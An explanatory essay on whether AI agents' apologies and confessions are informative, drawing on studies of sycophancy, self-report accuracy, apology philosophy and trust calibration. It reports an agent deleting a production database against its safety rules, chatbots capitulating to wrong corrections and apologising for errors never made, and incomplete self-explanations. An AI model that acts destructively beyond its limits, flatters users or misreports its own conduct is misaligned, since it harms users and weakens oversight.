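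Models can sometimes report accurately on their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey artificially activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Together, the three studies show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of its own truth. But their percentages can't be used to estimate how often a confession like the one at PocketOS is accurate, because the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones and none was asked to explain a damaging accident.

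An explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. The PocketOS agent blamed only itself, but its guess would have done no harm if the key it found had been less powerful. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete live data. He says Railway offered no way to restrict such keys. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's interface also added to the confusion afterwards by making backups look unavailable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, still describes all the backups as deleted.

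A company that treated the agent's confession as a complete explanation might add a firmer instruction not to guess and leave the key where it was. This risk complicates the usual preference for agents that accept all the blame. Earlier experiments found that an agent sometimes regains more trust by blaming the input than by blaming itself. That gives agents a reason to make excuses, but an outside cause can also be a true and useful part of the explanation.

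Baude's agent gave "carelessness" as the cause, which would fit almost any accidental deletion and doesn't tell the user which instruction or command to change. The explanation in the September case is more useful because the developer analysed what the script had done. Anyone can check whether a folder is a link, and whether a script follows it, without relying on what the agent says about itself.

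### Apologising for a correct answer

An agent can also apologise for an error it didn't make. Suppose the traveller from the earlier examples asked for 12 March, the assistant booked 12 March, and the traveller misremembers and complains. If the assistant apologises and moves the room to the 13th, it makes the booking wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The chatbots gave in to the objection in 58% of cases. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 15%, so about a quarter of the changes made the answer worse.

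These figures depend heavily on how often the chatbots were initially wrong and how the researchers worded their objections. They also come from old models. The 2026 comparison of a "know-it-all" GPT and a "second-guesser" Claude, mentioned earlier, suggests that the problem remains, and that a model trained to keep its answers when challenged could resist valid corrections.

An agent's admission of error is less informative the more often the agent also admits error when it is right. In an invented example, a traveller disputes 20 bookings, ten wrong and ten correct. One assistant admits error on nine of the wrong bookings and two of the correct ones, so 82% of its admissions (9 of 11) are justified. Another admits error on nine of the wrong bookings and eight of the correct ones, so only 53% of its admissions (9 of 17) are justified, barely above the 50% chance of error the traveller could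 have assumed without an admission.

Between people, apologising while innocent damages trust, as it did for the accountant who apologised for a fraud before the board cleared her of it. The people judging her learned that she was innocent, but a traveller who wrongly corrects an assistant may not discover the mistake until the hotel has no room for them, and may be pleased with the assistant until then. The harm to trust could come late, and the traveller might well blame the "corrected" booking on the assistant's original incompetence.

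Users may encourage unwarranted apologies. One poster in the FreeBSD thread was glad that language models had "become more apologetic again" after a phase in which they talked back when corrected. A developer who trains a model on how much users like its replies risks rewarding apologies whether or not there was an error. Asking the assistant to compare the booking with the original request before it apologises or defends itself would be a better test than asking whether it is sure.

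### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how Claude should behave. The company wants Claude to take ownership of its mistakes, care about their consequences and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. The constitution's list of professional standards includes being honest about what Claude did and didn't do, and about any mistakes it made.

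The experiments mostly support admitting an error that the user can see. They give less reason to expect that an admission will raise trust when the user can't see the error or when a plausible excuse is available. Anthropic's guidance is to be honest in those cases too, so honesty may sometimes reduce trust in the agent, which is appropriate if users trusted the agent more than it deserved.

The advice to learn from mistakes fits a human professional better than it fits many agents. An agent with no lasting memory makes the kind of empty promise described earlier when it tells a traveller that it has learned its lesson.

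The warning against self-punishment looks sensible, although no experiment described so far tested it directly. An engineer learns less from the PocketOS agent's dramatic claim that it violated every principle it was given than from its plain statement that it hadn't checked whether the test and live systems shared a volume. A long list of failings can also make a confession sound more thorough than it is.

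OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the opposite fault more directly. Its 2025 editions tell the assistant not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, although it may acknowledge why the user sees things differently. That rule is right for the traveller who misremembers the date, and the *SycEval* figures show why a developer would need it. The model still has the harder task of recognising when an objection contains a real reason to reconsider. The September 2025 edition also asks the assistant to limit the side effects of its actions and to be honest with users about them, which covers errors nobody has noticed yet.

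Both companies also ask for care before the damage is done. Anthropic's constitution says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. At PocketOS, such a pause would have been worth more than anything the agent could have said afterwards, since by its own account it should have asked first.

Agents don't always follow written guidance, however. The PocketOS agent had explicit safety rules in its instructions and deleted the volume anyway. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. Railway has since made deletions by the route the agent used reversible for 48 hours. That protects the customer even if the agent ignores its instructions, misunderstands what it did or never mentions it.

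## Whether a machine's apology should earn forgiveness

The question of whether software can apologise is easily confused with whether an AI agent's apology should change what the user does next, such as how carefully they check the next booking. A traveller may have good reason to act on what the assistant wrote even if they think it isn't really sorry. They may also be touched by its regret and still have no reason to trust it with a second hotel booking.

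### What a full apology contains

In a 2008 book, the philosopher Nick Smith described an ideal he called the categorical apology, the most serious kind one person can give another. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists its twelve features, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Smith's features | What a booking assistant can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The apology gets the facts right, names every harm and identifies the moral principle that makes it wrong, which both sides accept | A correct account of the booking, if it checks the record |
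| Responsibility | The speaker accepts blame, is the party actually to blame, addresses the victim directly and treats the victim as a moral agent | The right words, though the blame may belong to a company |
| Reform | The speaker commits to making amends and not reoffending | A corrected booking, and a lasting change only if something in the software or its saved settings changes |
| Feeling | The speaker regrets the act unconditionally, means the apology and feels sorrow or guilt | Words that describe such feelings |

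Most human apologies lack some of these features. Magnus and colleagues give the lowest rank to the recorded apology that callers hear while on hold to a bank. It acknowledges the delay and reaches the caller, but has few of the other features. They rank chatbots' apologies no higher, even when the wording suits the occasion.

Smith meant his list as a benchmark, not a definition, so a chatbot's failure to meet it doesn't prove that chatbots can't apologise. Magnus and colleagues need a separate argument for that stronger claim.

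### The charge of "bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for statements made without concern for whether they are true. Several writers have applied the term to chatbots' factual claims, and Magnus and colleagues extend it to chatbots' apologies.

Part of their case is that someone who says "I apologise" performs an act, much as an umpire does by calling a play. They argue that a speaker needs beliefs, intentions and an attitude towards their own conduct to perform it. A chatbot, they say, has none of these and writes "I" only because the word is so common in its training text.

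Whether a machine's apology should earn forgiveness is a moral question. Accepting an apology means treating the speaker as accountable and able to decide to change. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't make such a decision. Even if it did better after apologising, that wouldn't show that the apology had expressed a decision to change.

The claim about beliefs is more disputable. Magnus and colleagues cite two philosophers, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think advanced chatbots probably have representations that are at least somewhat like beliefs. The moral argument also depends partly on chatbots forgetting earlier conversations, which is less true of agents with a memory.

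Magnus and colleagues concede that "bullshit" doesn't quite fit apologies, which can be sincere or insincere but not true or false, so nobody can be indifferent to their truth. They suggest a broader meaning, in which an apology is bullshit if the speaker doesn't care what wrong, if any, took place. This version is easier to test in practice, because an indifferent agent will apologise whether or not it did anything wrong.

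Some agents apologise for errors they never made. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a blogger opened a new conversation by complaining that ChatGPT had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. It hadn't, but it apologised for overrating the candidate's "commanding physical presence". ChatGPT might just have been playing along with an obvious joke, but it also apologised for telling the blogger to plant radishes too late, which it had never done. It explained how it had come to give this advice and promised to do better. An honest reply would have been that it had no record of the advice.

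Some other models are better at apologising only when they are at fault. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told each model how the last round had ended and asked whether it wanted to apologise. In the larger set of games, which also described an earlier round, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised more often after betraying a cooperating opponent than after being betrayed, by 95 and 97 percentage points respectively. The difference was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.8, while Mistral Large 3 apologised slightly more often when it was the victim.

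Whether an agent's apologies are bullshit in the broader sense therefore depends on the agent. In this game, the term fits Mistral's apologies much better than GPT-5.5's or Gemini's, though none of this shows that any of the models felt sorry.

### Useful without remorse

One reply to the charge is to give chatbot apologies a more modest name. Ashktorab and colleagues, who include all three writers behind *Chatbot apologies*, accept for their experiment that a chatbot may produce only "quasi-apologies", words that would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. Quasi-apologies are enough for studying whether people prefer rote, empathic or explanatory wording.

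Magnus and colleagues don't think a chatbot's apology becomes worth having just because the user pretends the chatbot is sorry. They accept that it is useful to pretend a chatbot makes assertions, because a user who treats its output as testimony can learn something about the world. Similarly, people can find part of the sky by looking for Orion's belt without believing in the hunter Orion. But pretending that the chatbot is sorry teaches the user only about an imaginary chatbot.

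They allow an exception that weakens their conclusion considerably. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for worse mistakes, and didn't apologise when it had made none, users could learn something real from its apologies. In the game, GPT-5.5 and Gemini came close to not apologising when they had made no mistake. An apology can also state facts. "You asked for the 12th and I booked the 13th" is useful to the traveller even if the word "sorry" means nothing.

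Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, distinguish three functions of an apology. It comforts the victim, restores the offender's standing by showing that they accept the rule they broke, and gives the victim information to work out what went wrong and adjust their trust. An agent without remorse can still provide that information. Esterwood reports a similar division in robot research, where apologies are thought to work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by informing people.

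Forgiveness is harder to justify. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, whom Magnus and colleagues quote, writes that a victim who accepts an apology "in some way ratifies" the offender's change of heart. If the assistant has had no change of heart, the traveller has nothing to ratify. But the same reasoning counts against being angry with the assistant, since software that can't be accountable is a poor target for resentment. The traveller can let go of that anger without waiting for an apology. This reasoning doesn't apply to anger at a company that knowingly sold an assistant that misreads dates.

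### Who owes the apology

In early January 2026, several news outlets reported that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating a sexualised image of two young girls. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". Grok also wrote a note ending with "Deal with it" when asked for "a defiant non-apology" about the same incident.

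The heartfelt version stated that xAI was reviewing the matter to prevent a repeat. Techdirt found no evidence that the company saw a failure or was changing anything, and Grok went on producing similar images of women. User Mag's *is anyone going to take accountability* objects that such coverage makes it look as if somebody has taken responsibility when nobody has. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that journalists are helping xAI avoid responsibility this way.

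The company did apologise after an earlier scandal in which Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the xAI team blamed an update containing old code, which made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. The apology came from people who could change the software, and it named a cause they could fix. Confusingly, they posted it on Grok's own account, where readers also see text the chatbot generates on request.

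Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that AI systems can't be responsible for harm because they lack intention, moral understanding and the capacity to make amends. But they don't dismiss people who blame the AI. They treat blame as evidence of which humans or institutions failed, and sort it into three kinds:

- Ignorance ("I don't know how it works") suggests that the designers made the system too opaque.
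- Diminished control ("I couldn't change what it decided") suggests that the organisation using the system gave it too much authority.
- Condemnation ("it should never allow that to happen") suggests that the system crossed a moral line, for which several parties may be liable.

Their main example is a lawsuit in which families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. An apology from the algorithm would not settle the dispute, which is about what people at the company knew and decided.

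Complaints are a good reason to investigate but a weaker guide to who was at fault, because people can only complain about what they see. At PocketOS, the agent's guess was the most visible failure, but choices by the hosting company and the customer also contributed to the loss.

When an assistant books the wrong hotel night, the developer owes the customer an apology if it knew that its model misread dates and released it anyway. The travel firm owes one if it let the assistant book without first showing customers the date. The assistant can still deliver the message, and "We are responsible for this error and will refund the difference" is better than "I feel terrible", provided the firm has authorised the refund.

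### What "sorry" is worth to someone who checks

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable an agent is. According to Harland and colleagues, people who trust an agent too much rely on it where it puts them at risk, and people who trust too little don't accept an agent that could help them. Calibration also applies task by task, so a traveller might be right to trust an assistant with train tickets but not with hotels abroad.

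Suppose an assistant gets 2% of a company's hotel bookings wrong. Each error that nobody catches costs $200, and checking a booking takes $3 of somebody's time. Leaving a booking unchecked costs 0.02 × $200 = $4 on average, so it pays to check every one. (To keep things simple, assume that a check always catches the error and that fixing it is then free.)

The assistant now books a wrong night and writes "sorry". If the apology gives no information about future errors, the error rate is still 2% and the company should keep checking every booking. Checking would stop being worthwhile only if the rate fell below 1.5%, where an unchecked booking costs $3 on average.

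Suppose instead that the assistant explains that it misreads dates only for hotels in other time zones, which make up a fifth of the bookings. If the explanation is true and covers all its errors, the error rate is 10% in that fifth and zero elsewhere. The company can then limit its checks to those bookings, and its average cost falls to 0.2 × $3 = $0.60.

The table adds three other outcomes. In the last, staff make the bookings themselves, at an assumed cost of $10 each and an assumed error rate of zero.

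| What the company does next | Average cost per booking |
|---|---|
| Goes on checking every booking | $3.00 |
| Stops checking because the apology was reassuring | $4.00 |
| Checks only other time zones, and the explanation is true | $0.60 |
| Checks only other time zones, but the errors are spread evenly | $3.80 |
| Drops the assistant | $10.00 |

The explanation can be useful even if it misses some errors. If it covers a share *s* of them, checking only the bookings it identifies costs $0.60 + $4 × (1 − *s*), which is less than $3 if *s* is above 40%. Below 40%, acting on the explanation costs more than ignoring it. Agents' accounts of their own errors are often unreliable, so it would be sensible for the company to keep checking a sample of the other bookings for a while.

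### Telling people where an agent fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested something close to the time-zone explanation, though without an apology, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a warning whenever an item was of a type the AI often got wrong. The AI's answers were scripted, and on those types only 20% or 40% of them were right.

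People who saw the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone in two of the three tasks, reviews and birds. They didn't do significantly better overall than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. The warnings helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people with no AI, and the warnings prevented this.

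The warnings did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. As in some of the experiments on apologies, what people said about the AI did not reliably predict how they used it.

People also didn't use all the information they had. On reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right one time in five, and participants who saw warnings knew this. Since each review was either genuine or fake, they could have been right four times in five by reversing the AI's answer. Yet the difference between their performance on these reviews and that of other participants was not statistically significant. The saving from $3 to $0.60 is therefore a best case that assumes people act on what they learn.

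Information about an agent's limits can also make people less willing to rely on it. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes experiments that helped people notice that an AI's stated confidence didn't match its accuracy. They became less likely to follow an overconfident AI when it was wrong, but also more likely to reject it when it was right, and the combined results were no better. By contrast, in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), information about the situation helped people see where a system made errors and reduced their overreliance on it.

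Hardly anyone has measured whether an agent's reaction to its own error improves calibration. The closest attempt is *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that compares a score for human trust with a score for machine trust. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six occasions when people trusted the system too much, while one type of explanation did so on only one of four. These numbers are tiny, and on three of the six occasions people's trust actually rose, so the gap narrowed because the machine's score went up rather than because people became more careful.

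### The poor agent kept and the good one dropped

An apology can raise trust further than an agent's performance justifies. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the announced update left people trusting the AI more than they had at the start, although the AI was no more accurate than before its performance dropped. They may have trusted it too little at first, so this doesn't prove overtrust. Sen and Lee cite a more worrying earlier study, in which people judged agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none.

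Many people keep using an agent after serious errors, even without a good apology. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), errors didn't noticeably change how participants used AI if they felt it had made them more capable. One woman's chatbot failed ten hours before a meeting with investors, but she thought it had raised her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. Her choice to keep using it could be sensible if the gains are real. Another participant, who had received a made-up figure in investment advice, asked the chatbot how it would avoid repeating the error, and it replied with a fire emoji.

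The opposite mistake is common too. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites studies in which people followed an AI's advice against clear evidence, but also one in which people hesitated to accept predictions from a model that was substantially more accurate than humans, and the model's explanations didn't overcome their reluctance.

A warm apology would be safer if better behaviour reliably followed it. Ufeoshi and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5 and Gemini were told they had betrayed a cooperating opponent, they nearly always apologised and then cooperated at least 96% of the time. Claude cooperated 73% of the time after apologising and 41% when it had not apologised, so its apology was a useful signal. An apology from Mistral could predict less cooperation. After a round in which both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't.

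These models played against copies of themselves, and the researchers had assigned the earlier betrayal, so the figures are weak evidence of how an assistant will treat a traveller. They do show that the same words can predict very different behaviour from different agents. A user who has watched an agent for a while can judge it better by its record than by its manner.

Whether a soothing apology or a blunt denial does more harm depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. In the booking example, a company loses $1 per booking if it stops checking the assistant's work and $7 if it drops the assistant, compared with checking everything. A denial that led the company to drop the assistant would therefore do more harm than an apology that led it to stop checking. But if the assistant got 10% of bookings wrong, an unchecked booking would cost $20, which is $17 more than with checking. Dropping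 the assistant would still lose the company $7 per booking, so the apology would do more harm.

Reassurance after an error therefore does the most harm when it comes from the agents that make the most errors. A fair test would give each person one of two agents, one wrong 2% of the time and the other 10%, have both respond to errors in the same way, and count how often people check each agent's work. If an apology makes people check both agents less, it has raised trust without improving calibration. A response that improves calibration should lead people to check the more reliable agent less and the other one more.
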